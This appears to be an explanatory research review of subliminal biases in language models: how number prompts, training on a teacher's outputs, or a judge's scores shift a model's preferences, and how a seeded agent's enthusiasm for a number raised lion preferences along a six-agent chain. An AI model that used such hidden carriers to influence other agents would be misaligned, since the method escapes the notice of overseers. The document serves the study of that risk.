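# Whether subliminal biases spread through networks of language-model agents

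## What a subliminal bias is and how it could pass between agents

A subliminal bias is a shift in a language model's behaviour caused by text or data whose meaning seems unrelated to that behaviour. For instance, a model that has just read praise of some number may become more likely to name a particular animal as its favourite. Most research concerns one model at a time, or a pair in which one model trains on the other's output. But developers increasingly connect models into networks, for trading or for writing software, where each model reads what others have written. This raises the question of whether a subliminal bias in one model can reach the rest through ordinary messages and, if so, how far it spreads before it fades and how anyone would detect it.

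Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Thought Virus* with models connected in a line. They instructed the first model to favour the number 613 and to spread its enthusiasm, and it wrote about 613 to the second. None of the messages mentioned lions, because the researchers discarded the few conversations (under 1%) that mentioned the animal they were testing for. When they asked the second model for its favourite animal, it answered "lion" more often than the same model did without a prior conversation.

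The number 613 is the carrier here, meaning the visible material that conveys the bias, and naming the lion is the target, the behaviour that the carrier shifts. A reader of the log can see one model recommend 613 to the next, but will find nothing that points to lions. The pairing of number and animal is also specific to a model, so a model of another make in the line might take up the enthusiasm for 613 without naming the lion more often than before.

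### Tokens, context and weights

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are small units of text such as a word or a piece of one (OpenAI, *Model Spec*, 2025). At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary of tens of thousands. Software then picks the next token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Zur, Loftus and colleagues point out in *It's Owl in the Numbers* that even a model instructed to love owls gives a little probability to unrelated words. A model asked for its favorite animal can therefore answer "panda" on one run and "lion" on the next. A bias is a change in these probabilities, so a single answer can't reveal it. Researchers either ask the question a few hundred times and count the answers, or read the probability directly from the model, usually as a logarithm (the log-probability).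 Either way, they need to compare the result with the model's base rate, which is how often it names the lion with no conversation beforehand.

We can write the probability that a model gives answer y to question x as p(y | x, s; θ), where s is its system prompt and θ is its weights. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training has set. The system prompt contains standing instructions that whoever runs the model puts before the conversation. A user message comes after it and holds the request or, in OpenAI's words, serves as "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". The system prompt and messages together make up the context. The two ways to make "lion" more likely are to change the context and to change θ. A change in the context lasts as long as the text stays there, while a change in the weights affects every later conversation with the model.

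### Agents and topologies

An agent is a language model that receives messages, acts or replies, and may pass messages to other models. What one agent writes can reach the next as an ordinary user message, as it did in the 613 case. Only the first model there, the seeded agent, had an unusual system prompt. The others had a standard prompt asking them to be helpful, and otherwise received only messages.

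The topology of a network is the pattern of who sends messages to whom. In a chain, each agent writes only to the next. In a two-way chain, messages pass down the line to the last agent, and then replies come back up. A hub-and-spoke network has one central agent that exchanges messages with all the others, which do not write to each other. In a fully connected network, every agent writes to every other.

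For a spreading bias, the most obvious difference between network layouts is distance, measured in hops, or messages passed from one agent to the next. In a chain of six agents, the last is five hops from the first. If one of the six is a hub linked to all the others, no two agents are more than two hops apart. If every agent is linked to every other, each pair is one hop apart, and there are fifteen links. Short distances alone may not determine how well the bias spreads, since an agent with five correspondents also reads a lot of text that doesn't carry it.

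### The standard teacher-student experiment

Much of what researchers know about subliminal bias comes from a setting with no conversation at all. In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a teacher model's trait by training on the teacher's seemingly unrelated outputs. Alex Cloud and colleagues first described it in 2025, in large part with OpenAI models that outsiders can no longer fine-tune, that is, train further on data of their own. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the work on models whose weights anyone can download. With owls as the example, the procedure goes like this:

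1. The researchers give an ordinary model a system prompt saying that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. This is the teacher.
2. They show the teacher a few numbers and ask it to continue the list with up to ten more, each between 0 and 999. They collect 30,000 such lists.
3. A filter throws out anything that is not a correctly formatted list of numbers. They keep 10,000 of the rest.
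4. They take a fresh copy of the original model, without the owl prompt, and fine-tune it on those lists. This is the student.
5. They put 50 differently worded questions about favourite animals to the student, 100 times each, and count how often it names the owl.

Training on lists of numbers might change a model's answers about animals regardless of which model wrote them. To check this, Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a control student in the same way on lists from a model with no special prompt, and compared it with the student of the primed teacher. In one case they had primed the teacher to favour Donald Trump instead of an animal. The control student named him in about 0.06% of its answers, and the other student did so in about 78%. Not every comparison showed such a large difference, and one of the three models they tested showed almost no effect. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*,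 Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) ran a version with cats and also tested the model before training. It named the cat in 3.1% of its answers, and the control student did so in 2.9%, so training on numbers alone had almost no effect. The student of the cat-loving teacher named the cat in 91.1% of its answers.

Slight tendencies spread over thousands of lists seem to carry the preference in this experiment. Van der Weijden and colleagues found no particular number that accounted for it. When they trained a simple classifier to tell a primed teacher's lists from control lists, it scored 0.53, where guessing would score 0.50.

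A preference can get into such data because the teacher's prompt affects every probability the teacher computes, including those for numbers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes this in terms of context distillation, a known technique for moving a prompt's effect into a model's weights. If s* is the owl prompt, θ₀ the original weights and x a request for numbers, the teacher's lists y are random draws from p(y | x, s*; θ₀). Training adjusts the student's weights θ to make those lists as probable as possible under an ordinary prompt s, by minimising the average of −log p(y | x, s; θ). Teacher and student start with identical weights and differ only in the prompt, so training has to build the owl prompt's effect on the numbers into θ.

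Hu and colleagues also prove that, given unlimited and unfiltered data and under mild conditions on the model, no other system prompt would fit the lists as well as the one that produced them. Real experiments use limited data and usually filter it, so the proof does not cover them exactly. But it helps clarify the phrase "no apparent connection", which means that neither a person nor a filter would find owls in the lists, though the lists may still contain enough information to identify the sentence about owls. The proof does not explain why a student that has learned the prompt's effect on numbers should also learn its effect on answers to questions about animals.

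The target can also be a skill, rather than a taste in animals or politicians. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), the teacher was a model trained to count how often a letter occurs in a string of words. A student trained only on this teacher's answers to unrelated instructions improved from 27.3% to 59.8% accuracy at counting letters, while the teacher scored 95.2%.

### Three routes between agents

An agent can pick up a bias from text it reads, without any change to its weights. Zur and colleagues call this subliminal prompting. When a certain number is in its context, a model names a certain animal more often, perhaps because the probabilities of the two tokens are entangled and rise together. The bias in the 613 case spreads this way. The effect on any one agent is temporary, because deleting the conversation returns the agent to its base rate. The network may take longer to recover, because a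 message already sent stays in the next agent's context even after the sender is reset.

Weckbecker and colleagues name two further conditions for the bias to get past the first recipient by this route. The carrier must work from a user message as well as from a system prompt, and it must survive rewording, because each agent writes its own message instead of copying the last one. An agent also has to mention the number, which occasionally did not happen in their experiments.

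The second route is training on text. A developer may train one agent on another's messages, or the messages may end up on the web and get into a training set from there. The student then has the bias in its weights, and its context contains no carrier to find.

A bias in a model's weights persists, but it may not show in every conversation. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a student model on lists from a teacher model that favored wolves, always using the same system prompt. In one setting, the student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers with that prompt and 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% before training. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights and appeared only with LoRA, a common method that uses less computing power and trains a small addition to the original weights, which stay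 frozen.

I would not take "artifact" in their title to cover every kind of subliminal learning.

Li and colleagues produced a similar effect in a small image-recognition network with no such add-on. A student that started from the teacher's initial weights learned to classify handwritten digits with 75% accuracy without ever seeing one, by matching the teacher's unrelated outputs on random noise. A student that started from different weights stayed at chance, around 10%. According to Hu and colleagues, transfer between language models is also most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model, although it can occur between different models when the training questions range widely. Transfer is therefore most likely in a network made of copies of one model.

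The third route is scoring, in which the student never reads any text from the biased model. Developers often have one model judge another's attempts, then train the second model towards the attempts that the judge rated highly. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, had a neutral student write five number lists for each request. They then calculated how much more probable each list was for a judge with an animal-loving prompt than for the same judge with a neutral prompt. The list with the largest difference became the preferred answer and the list with the smallest became the rejected one, so each comparison passed on a single bit of information. Training on these choices raised the student's preference for the judge's animal relative to a control, and training with the labels swapped lowered it, though the results were uneven across animals.

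In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used a setup closer to ordinary practice. Their student wrote eight attempts at a list of numbers or invented syllables, the judge gave each one a score, and training favoured those that scored above the rest of their group. They compared pairs of runs whose judges preferred different animals. Of 46 usable combinations of student, judge, carrier and animal pair, 17 showed a statistically reliable drift towards the judge's animal. In two of the combinations, they removed only the part of the reward on which the two judges differed, and the drift went away, which is good evidence that the scores carried it.

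The drifts were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%, and in several of the 17 combinations the student's answers did not detectably change. With judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers, however, some of the disposition did show in the student's writing. Like training on text, this route changes the student's weights, so the bias remains after a conversation ends.

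### Persuasion, injection and hidden messages

*Model Hypnosis* (Boix-Adsera and Tessler, 2026) defines a subliminal cue as one that neither tells the model which answer to give nor offers evidence for it, and reports that irrelevant wording affects even frontier reasoning models. Overt persuasion is not subliminal, because the message states the view that is spreading. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun, 2026), for example, a minority of agents with fixed extreme opinions argued with the rest, whose opinions then shifted. Prompt injection is not subliminal either, because the text contains an instruction. OpenAI's rules try to neutralise such instructions by giving quoted text and tool output no authority, but this does little against a number that carries no instruction. Steganography also differs, because the sender deliberately encodes a hidden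 message, whereas the seeded agent in the 613 case had instructions about a number and none about lions.

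## Experiments on single models: why an unrelated number can shift a preference

In 2025 Zur and colleagues offered the first explanation of why praise of a number might change a model's favourite animal. They proposed that a number and an animal can become linked, so that whatever makes a model more likely to produce one also makes it more likely to produce the other. They call this token entanglement and trace it to the last step of the model's computation, which converts an internal state into probabilities.

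### Output vectors and the softmax bottleneck

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, which build up a long list of numbers at each position in the text. This list is the hidden state, h, and its length (the hidden dimension) is typically a few thousand. The model also stores an output vector, u, of the same length for every token in its vocabulary. These vectors stay the same whatever the model is reading. To score a token as a candidate for the next one, the model multiplies each entry of u by the matching entry of h and adds up the products:

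logit = u · h

A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials for all tokens. If one token's logit rises by 1 and another's stays the same, the odds of the first against the second go up by a factor of about 2.7.

A model could adjust each token's logit separately only if all the output vectors were at right angles to each other. A space with d dimensions has room for only d such vectors, but a vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so some vectors have to overlap. This limit is called the softmax bottleneck. Any change in h that raises one token's logit also raises the logits of tokens whose vectors point in a similar direction.

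We can see the effect with three tokens in two dimensions:

| Token | Output vector u | Logit when h = (0, 1) | Logit when h = (1.5, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| lion | (2, 0) | 0 | 3 |
| panda | (0, 2) | 2 | 3 |
| 613 | (1.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 3 |

The vector for 613 is three quarters of the lion's plus one quarter of the panda's, so its logit can't change unless at least one of theirs does. Suppose that praise of 613 moves the hidden state in the direction of that token's vector, from (0, 1) to (1.5, 1.5). The logit of 613 rises by 2.5, the lion's by 3 and the panda's by only 1. If the model must choose between the two animals, its chance of picking the lion rises from 12% to 50%. The effect also runs from the lion to the number. Adding (1, 0) to the hidden state raises the lion's logit by 2 and that of 613 by 1.5, and doesn't change the panda's.

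### From owls to 087 and back

To find numbers entangled with an animal, Zur and colleagues told a model in its system prompt that it loved owls, asked for its favourite animal, and checked which number had the highest probability as the answer. One number they found this way was 087. Next, they told the model that it loved the number 087 instead of owls, and asked the same question. "Owl" went from a probability of about 1% to being one of the five most likely tokens. The largest increase came with the number 23, which raised the probability of "cat" from 1% to 90%. The odds rose from 1:99 to 9:1, or almost 900-fold, which requires the logit for "cat" to rise by about 6.8 relative to the rest.

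The second half of this procedure provides the evidence. The number was chosen because its probability rose when the model preferred owls, so that rise is unsurprising, and many other numbers may have risen nearly as much. It is more surprising that the number then shifts the model's preference back toward owls.

Prompting with a number worked for 12 of 18 animals, while training on a teacher's number lists had worked for 7 in the original experiments on subliminal learning. Both methods worked for bears, cats and penguins, and neither worked for bulls, dogs and lions, which Zur and colleagues take as a sign that entanglement drives both effects. It could also be that a model names some animals more readily than others, whichever method is used. Prompting may also have failed for lions mainly because of the number chosen. Weckbecker and colleagues, who used the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, put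 each number from 000 to 999 into the system prompt in turn and kept those that raised the target most, rather than reading candidates off the output probabilities. This is how they found 613. They also point out that earlier work did not always report the effect of a randomly chosen number, so some of the rise in such experiments could come from telling the model to love any number at all.

In *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, Chauhan and Shah (2026) found a similar pattern in a much smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with a larger set of 56 animals. For each animal, they took the number that worked best and divided the animal's probability after a "you love" prompt with that number by its probability after an empty prompt. The ratio exceeded 1 for 52 animals and exceeded 10 for 35. When they used the difference between the two probabilities, only 41 animals showed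 an increase. The counts of 52 and 41 should match, because a ratio is above 1 exactly when the difference is above 0, so the methods must have differed in some other way. I'd trust the lower count, though even that benefits from choosing the best number for each animal.

Ratios can also mislead because they were largest for the animals that the model rarely names. An animal's rarity accounted for about 70% of the variation in the logarithm of the ratio, compared with 9% of the variation in the plain difference. Chauhan and Shah attribute most of this apparent pattern to arithmetic, because the starting probability is both the measure of rarity and the denominator of the ratio. A very large ratio can therefore mainly reflect a starting probability near zero.

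### Whether the overlap is large enough

The argument from the softmax bottleneck shows that some overlap must exist, but not that it is large. A commenter on the forum version of the post by Zur and colleagues objected that random vectors in thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles anyway. A rough calculation supports the objection. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures their overlap, and is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For random vectors in 4,000 dimensions, the cosine is typically about 0.016. Even the best match for a given animal among a thousand numbers would reach only about 0.05. If the vectors had equal length, pushing the hidden state towards that number enough to raise its logit by 10 would raise the animal's logit by 0.5. To match the cat's gain of 6.8, the number's logit would have to rise by more than 130.

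So limited room for the output vectors does not by itself produce a jump from 1% to 90%. Either training has placed the vectors of some numbers and animals much closer together than chance would, or the earlier layers link the number to the animal before the output vectors are used. Another reader noted that Zur and colleagues had not directly compared the output vectors of "owl" and "087".

Others have since made such comparisons, mostly in models that they had trained. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, raised the probability of a single word in a teacher model and measured which other words became more probable in the student. Across the vocabulary, the increase in a word's probability had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the similarity between its output vector and that of the original word. But the words that rose most were closely related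 to the original, such as "eight" and "nine" for "seven", and "eagle" for "owl". The result is good evidence that output vectors can carry a change from one word to another, but weaker evidence that they connect "owl" to an unrelated number such as 087.

Chauhan and Shah found that similar vectors are not sufficient for a number to shift a preference. They compared Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with its base model, the version before the developer trained it to follow instructions. The two models' output vectors are nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.979. Yet a number shifted the preference for 18 of 20 animals in the instruction-trained model, and for only 1 of 20 in the base model.

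One possible reason is that a base model doesn't treat "you love 613" as something to act on, so its hidden state never moves towards the number. Another is that later training taught the model something specific about preferences. Chauhan and Shah call their result suggestive and propose separating the two explanations by replacing "you love 613" with a neutral statement such as "the number is 613". If the neutral statement had no effect, an agent in a network could presumably pass on a column of figures without passing on a bias, and only messages that express a liking for a number would be a concern.

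### The same number in other scripts

A number can shift a preference even when it isn't written with the digits 0 to 9. *Mechanisms of Subliminal Learning*, a student poster from Harvard by Boonbandansook, Chooi and colleagues, reports that telling a model to love a number entangled with an animal raised the probability of that animal from 1% to 93%. The probability was 75% when the number was written in Roman numerals, 71% in Chinese numerals and 34% in Thai numerals.

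These numerals share few or no tokens with the decimal version, so the effect can't depend on the exact tokens in the prompt. A model given "XXIII" presumably represents the quantity 23 and comes to prefer the cat through that representation. This doesn't rule out entanglement, because a model prompted to love "XXIII" may also become more likely to write "23", which would move its hidden state towards the decimal token. The fall to 34% for Thai could be because the model reads Thai numerals less reliably.

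In a network, rewording may weaken the carrier without removing it. An agent that receives "613" and writes "six hundred and thirteen" could still pass on the bias. However, the poster describes the result as happening "sometimes", and a change of script is only one kind of rewording.

### Copying a hidden state from one prompt to another

*Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (Velmurugan, 2026), the most detailed test of the hypothesis so far, separates several meanings of "entangled". It tested two models from the same release, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, which have 8 and 70 billion weights. The tests covered 18 animals and all 1,110 numbers of up to three digits that have their own token in these models, counting versions with leading zeros separately. Each system prompt told the model to love one number, and the answer began with "My favorite animal is the" so that the next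 token would be an animal.

Velmurugan first tested how well the fixed output vectors predict which numbers raise the probability of which animals. For each animal, the test correlated the similarity between its vector and each number's vector with the animal's log-probability under that number. The average correlation was 0.188 in the smaller model and 0.108 in the larger. Squaring these correlations suggests that the vectors explain roughly 4% and 1% of the variation. Part of the correlation was not specific to the animal, since subtracting the correlation obtained with the other 17 animals' vectors left 0.155 in the smaller model and 0.046 in the larger.

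If the output vectors explain so little, the earlier layers are the natural place to look. To find out when a number begins to determine the animal, Velmurugan copied hidden states between prompts:

1. Run the model on two prompts that differ only in the number. One is the donor and the other the recipient.
2. Stop the recipient's run partway through the layers, and replace the hidden state at the last position with the donor's state from the same depth.
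3. Let the remaining layers finish. They can still read the recipient's own number earlier in the text.
4. Check whether the final scores for the animals match the donor's original scores or the recipient's.

The comparison used 128 pairs of numbers, copying the state in both directions at five depths. A regression estimated how closely the final score followed the donor's, where 0 means not at all and 1 means completely. Halfway through the layers, the estimate was 0.038 in the 8B model, so copying the state there had little effect, and 0.773 in the 70B model, where the answer mostly followed the copied state.

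| Share of the layers completed | Donor's influence, 8B | Donor's influence, 70B |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| 50% | 0.038 | 0.773 |
| 75% | 0.592 | 0.938 |
| about 90% | 0.780 | 0.948 |
| about 97% | 0.974 | 0.984 |

The high values in the last row are close to inevitable, because a state copied just before the end leaves the model little chance to change its answer. How early the influence appears is more informative. Velmurugan summarised this with the area under the curve of influence against depth, which was 0.254 for the smaller model and 0.540 for the larger. The area was greater in the larger model for all 18 animals. The larger model's extra layers (80 against 32) don't fully explain the difference, because with exactly eight layers left to run, the donor's influence was 0.592 in the smaller model and 0.948 in the larger. Matching the results with the wrong donors brought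 the influence close to zero, as expected.

In the larger model, then, the middle layers compute much of the number's effect on the choice of animal, well before the output vectors turn the state into probabilities. This fits poorly with the idea that the link is mainly in those vectors. But the copied state contains everything the model has computed at that position, so the experiment doesn't identify which part of it connects a number to an animal. And with only one pair of models, it's too early to conclude that larger models generally compute this effect earlier.

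### Models that have no token for 613

The explanation so far assumes that a number is a single token with its own output vector, which is true for the Llama models above. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) explains that newer versions of Llama have a separate token for every number of one, two or three digits, whereas Qwen models split numbers into single digits. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) likewise counts one token for "100" in Llama-3 and three in Qwen. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) confirms that Qwen2.5 gives each digit its own token.

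The number 613 increases Qwen2.5-7B's preference for lions. The model reads it as "6", "1" and "3", so it has no output vector for 613 that could overlap with the lion's. It has vectors for the three digits, but 136 and 631 use the same ones. If overlap between the digits' vectors and the lion's explained the whole effect, reordering the digits should make little difference, which would be easy to test. If overlap doesn't explain the whole effect, the model's layers must combine the digits into a representation of 613 and connect it to lions.

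The same problem affects the original evidence. Zur and colleagues describe "087" as a token, but they report results for Qwen2.5-7B, whose tokenizer splits 087 into three tokens and 23 into two. The behaviour they observed may be real, but their explanation, taken literally, fits Llama better than Qwen2.5-7B.

Velmurugan also looked for the association in two small models from the next Qwen generation, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B. The question was whether the numbers that become more likely when the model loves an animal are also the ones that make that animal more likely. In the Llama models, the average correlation between the two directions was positive but small, at 0.109 for 8B and 0.085 for 70B. In the Qwen3 models, across all 1,000 three-digit strings, it was about −0.05 in both. (A positive correlation did appear under one way of scoring numbers made of several tokens, but it came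 from mixing numbers of different lengths.)

This failure doesn't contradict the lion result. A correlation over a thousand numbers describes the overall trend, and a few strong pairs could exist without affecting it much. Weckbecker and colleagues searched through a thousand numbers to find the few with the largest effect. The models also differ in generation and size, so Qwen2.5-7B might behave differently from a Qwen3 model with less than a quarter as many weights. Some evidence suggests that output vectors matter in Qwen2.5-7B when the symbols are single tokens. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* reports that these vectors predict which answer letters a student picks up most strongly from a biased teacher in multiple-choice questions.

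The network study chose its numbers by their effect on behaviour, so its results don't depend on whether token entanglement is the right explanation. But without a good explanation, nobody can predict from Qwen2.5's output vectors which numbers would shift a given preference, so researchers still have to find them by testing.

### Why prompting and training can give different results

Zur and colleagues also proposed entanglement as an explanation for subliminal learning. They reasoned that a teacher that prefers owls writes 087 slightly more often, and that training a student to write 087 more often also makes it more likely to say "owl". To test this, they stopped a teacher from using tokens it gave a probability below 5%, since entangled numbers usually fall in that range. The success rate for owls in GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, dropped from 60% to about 28%. They accept that another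 mechanism may account for the remaining effect.

The order of the numbers matters a great deal. Cloud and colleagues rearranged the numbers in the training lists in an experiment in their original work, which a reader pointed out in a comment on the forum post by Zur and colleagues. Every number still appeared as often as before, but much less of the preference reached the student. If individual entangled numbers carried most of the signal, rearranging them should have had little effect. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, also cite work in which transfer survived training on non-entangled tokens alone, and they and others now explain the effect of training by different mechanisms.

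The two effects can also occur separately. Nief and colleagues saw no subliminal learning when they trained Llama 3.1, although numbers in the prompt do shift animal preferences in Llama-3.1-8B. Velmurugan tested whether the measurements from prompting could predict which of 16 animal preferences a student would acquire in training. The state-copying measure had almost no predictive value, with a rank correlation of 0.11. Similarity of output vectors did better, at 0.56, but missed Velmurugan's preset threshold for significance.

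We should therefore not expect a model to acquire a love of owls just from having an owl-loving teacher's number lists pasted into its context. Those lists contain slight tendencies that training adds up over thousands of examples. They include no instruction to love anything, and no one chose the numbers for their effect. The prompt "You love the number 23", by contrast, instructs the model to care about a single number chosen for its effect. If the pasted lists had no effect, that would be compatible with the cat's jump to 90%, and we would learn little from it about a network in which agents recommend a number to each other, as they did with 613.

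### What this implies for networks of different models

Weckbecker and colleagues expect that a model from another family could repeat 613 without linking it to lions. The number could still change that model's answers, because its weights might link 613 to another animal. Work on training also suggests that the links between preferences and numbers differ between models. Blank and colleagues extracted the internal change that a preference produces in OLMo-3-7B, and found that using it to predict the number lists of a Qwen2.5-7B with the same preference made the predictions worse.

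Different models may share some of these links. A reader of the post by Zur and colleagues commented that plate 121 in an 1827 book of American birds shows a snowy owl, and that some ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude models associate 121 with owls, though only weakly. Models that learned from the same books and web pages could easily share associations that look arbitrary to us. Boix-Adsera and Tessler studied other irrelevant details in prompts across 16 models and found that details that pushed one model towards an answer usually pushed another in the same direction, most reliably within a model family. Mixing models should therefore reduce the spread of a subliminal bias, but how much probably depends on where the link came from.

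A bias might pass through an agent that doesn't show it. Suppose three agents are arranged in a line, where the first and last are copies of Qwen2.5-7B and the middle one is a Llama model. The middle agent might read the praise of 613 and repeat it, but name the lion no more often than usual. The last agent could then read about 613 and favour the lion. Anyone who tested only the middle agent would wrongly conclude that the bias had died out. Weckbecker and colleagues built each of their networks from copies of a single model, so their experiments did not test this possibility.

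## The six-agent experiment: what one seeded agent passed to the others

The most direct evidence on whether a subliminal bias can travel through a network comes from the experiment with the number 613. Weckbecker and colleagues posted the paper in February 2026 with the subtitle *Viral Misalignment via Subliminal Prompting in Multi-Agent Systems*, then changed the subtitle to *Spreading Subliminal Biases in Multi-Agent Systems* for ICML, a large machine-learning conference held in July. (BIFOLD, a research institute in Berlin, lists the paper alongside work from the conference's workshops.) The new subtitle fits the results better, because the agents' animal preferences changed clearly, but the truthfulness of their answers changed very little.

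### Six copies of one model

Each network had six copies of the same model, numbered 0 to 5. Most results are for Qwen2.5-7B, with a smaller set for Llama-3.1-8B. The agents formed either a chain or a two-way chain. In the two-way chain, each agent read its successor's reply before giving a final answer.

The researchers tested the ten animals that Zur and colleagues had studied in Qwen2.5-7B. For each animal, they used the ten numbers that, in a system prompt, most increased how often the model named that animal, plus ten random numbers for comparison. They ran 20 conversations per number and discarded the few that mentioned the animal. They then asked the agents for their favourite animal and sampled 200 answers per agent.

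The comparison with random numbers is the best feature of this design. Conversations about 613 and conversations about a random number start from the same instructions and pass through the same number of agents. If Agent 5 names the lion more often after conversations about 613, by more than chance would produce, then the choice of number at Agent 0, five hops earlier, must have caused the difference.

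The agents passed the number down the line as an open request, and only its link to lions was hidden. Agent 0's system prompt gave it a love of the number, and the opening message told it to get everyone to mention the number often and with enthusiasm. Each agent then had to answer the message it received and write a short order for the next agent. The standard system prompt for Agents 1 to 5 also told them to consider their colleagues' input and form their own opinions.

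*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study of ideas that agents spread openly, describes the earlier experiment as one in which an agent shifts the dispositions of others "without either party noticing". This is a fair description of the preference for lions but not of the carrier, which an agent could hardly miss after receiving an order about it. The design also doesn't show how often an agent with an odd preference would mention it unprompted during another job. That would matter a good deal in a working network, where most agents have no reason to discuss their favourite number.

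### The effect at each hop

Weckbecker and colleagues isolated the effect of the particular number by dividing the rate after chosen numbers by the rate after random numbers. A ratio of 1 means the chosen numbers did no better than random ones. The table gives each animal's average ratio over its ten chosen numbers, for Qwen2.5-7B in the one-way chain. The last row is the geometric mean of the ten animals' ratios, which averages them on a logarithmic scale so that one very large value doesn't dominate.

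| Animal | Agent 0 | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | 20.2 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Orangutan | 79.4 | 8.4 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Kangaroo | 5.6 | 5.7 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Panda | 6.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Chimpanzee | 217.3 | 6.7 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Penguin | 3.4 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Elephant | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
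| Dolphin | 4.6 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Giraffe | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Koala | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Geometric mean | 8.5 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

Agent 0's figures are high partly because the researchers chose the numbers for their effect in a system prompt, and Agent 0 has its number in its system prompt. The evidence for transfer therefore begins at Agent 1, which only read a message. At Agent 1, the typical animal was still about three times as common after a chosen number as after a random one.

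As Chauhan and Shah also found, the largest ratios belong to animals that the model almost never names. The most effective number for the chimpanzee made Agent 0 name it 813 times as often as random numbers did. Since no rate can exceed 100%, the rate with random numbers must have been 0.12% or less. The chosen numbers multiplied that rate by 217 on average, so they produced the chimpanzee in at most 27% of answers, which is still a big effect. By Agent 1, the average ratio had dropped from 217 to 6.7.

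Weckbecker and colleagues use the lion as their main illustration, but its ratio of 2.1 at Agent 5, the end of the chain, is the highest of the ten. The orangutan's ratio started much higher than the lion's and fell to 1.3, so a strong effect on the seeded agent doesn't guarantee that the effect will last down the chain.

### The two-way chain and the second model

The two-way chain gave similar results to the one-way chain, with no significant differences. This is unsurprising for Agent 5, which is last in line and gets no replies, so it reads the same kind of message in both layouts. Only Agents 0 to 4 receive anything extra, and it comes from agents further from the seed, where the bias is weaker. The comparison therefore tests whether replies strengthen a bias that an agent already has. With this much variation between numbers, a modest strengthening could easily have gone undetected.

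Weckbecker and colleagues also began the agent's reply with "My favourite animal is the" and measured the log-probabilities of different animals coming next. The overall pattern matched the counts, but the method put the panda and penguin too low and the giraffe and chimpanzee too high. The researchers suspect that the fixed opening caused these mismatches, since a model that would otherwise have begun its answer differently may also have named a different animal.

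For Llama-3.1-8B, the paper reports only log-probabilities, because several of the animals were too rare to appear reliably in a sample of 200 answers. An animal that a model names once in a thousand answers will be missing from about four in five samples of that size. The Llama results are therefore evidence that the bias shifts a second model's probabilities in a similar way, but not that a person chatting with the agents would notice a difference.

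Llama has a single token for the number and Qwen2.5 doesn't, so the similarity between the two models also suggests that the bias can spread with or without one.

### Any number, or this number

The largest figures in the study compare an agent with the base rate instead of with random numbers. On average, the ten chosen numbers made Agent 0 name the lion 427 times as often as the base rate, and made Agent 5 do so 3.1 times as often. The base rate came from a model with no conversation and no system prompt, so this comparison changes several things at once. We can split it into two factors:

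chosen rate ÷ base rate = (random rate ÷ base rate) × (chosen rate ÷ random rate)

The first factor measures what talk about any beloved number does to the lion. The second measures what the choice of number adds.

| Lion, average over ten numbers | Agent 0 | Agent 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers against the base rate | about 21 | about 1.5 |
| Chosen numbers against random numbers | 20.2 | 2.1 |
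| Chosen numbers against the base rate | 427 | 3.1 |
| Share of answers naming the lion, random numbers | at most 1.5% | at most 0.1% |
| Share of answers naming the lion, chosen numbers | at most 31% | at most 0.2% |

At Agent 0, roughly half of the effect, measured on a logarithmic scale, does not depend on which number the researchers used. This may be because a model with no system prompt tends to disclaim any favourite animal or give a stock answer, while a model told to love something is playing a character, who can have unusual tastes. This general effect had almost vanished by Agent 5, whose system prompt contains no instructions to love anything.

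The percentages in the table are upper limits. The best lion number raised Agent 0's rate to 1,386 times the base rate, and no rate can exceed 100%, so the base rate was at most about 0.07%. Multiplying this figure by each ratio gives the other limits. At Agent 5, chosen numbers produced the lion in at most about one answer in 450, and random numbers in at most about half as many. If each of the 20 conversations about a number supplied 200 answers, the 4,000 answers would include at most nine lions for a typical chosen number and four for a typical random one.

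The same split shows that most of the largest increase reported at the end of the chain would have occurred with almost any number. Weckbecker and colleagues report that the rate at Agent 5 was up to 437 times the base rate. But the rate with the best number at Agent 5 was at most 7.2 times the average rate with random numbers for any animal. For the animal with the 437-fold increase, random numbers alone must therefore have raised the rate at least 60-fold on average.

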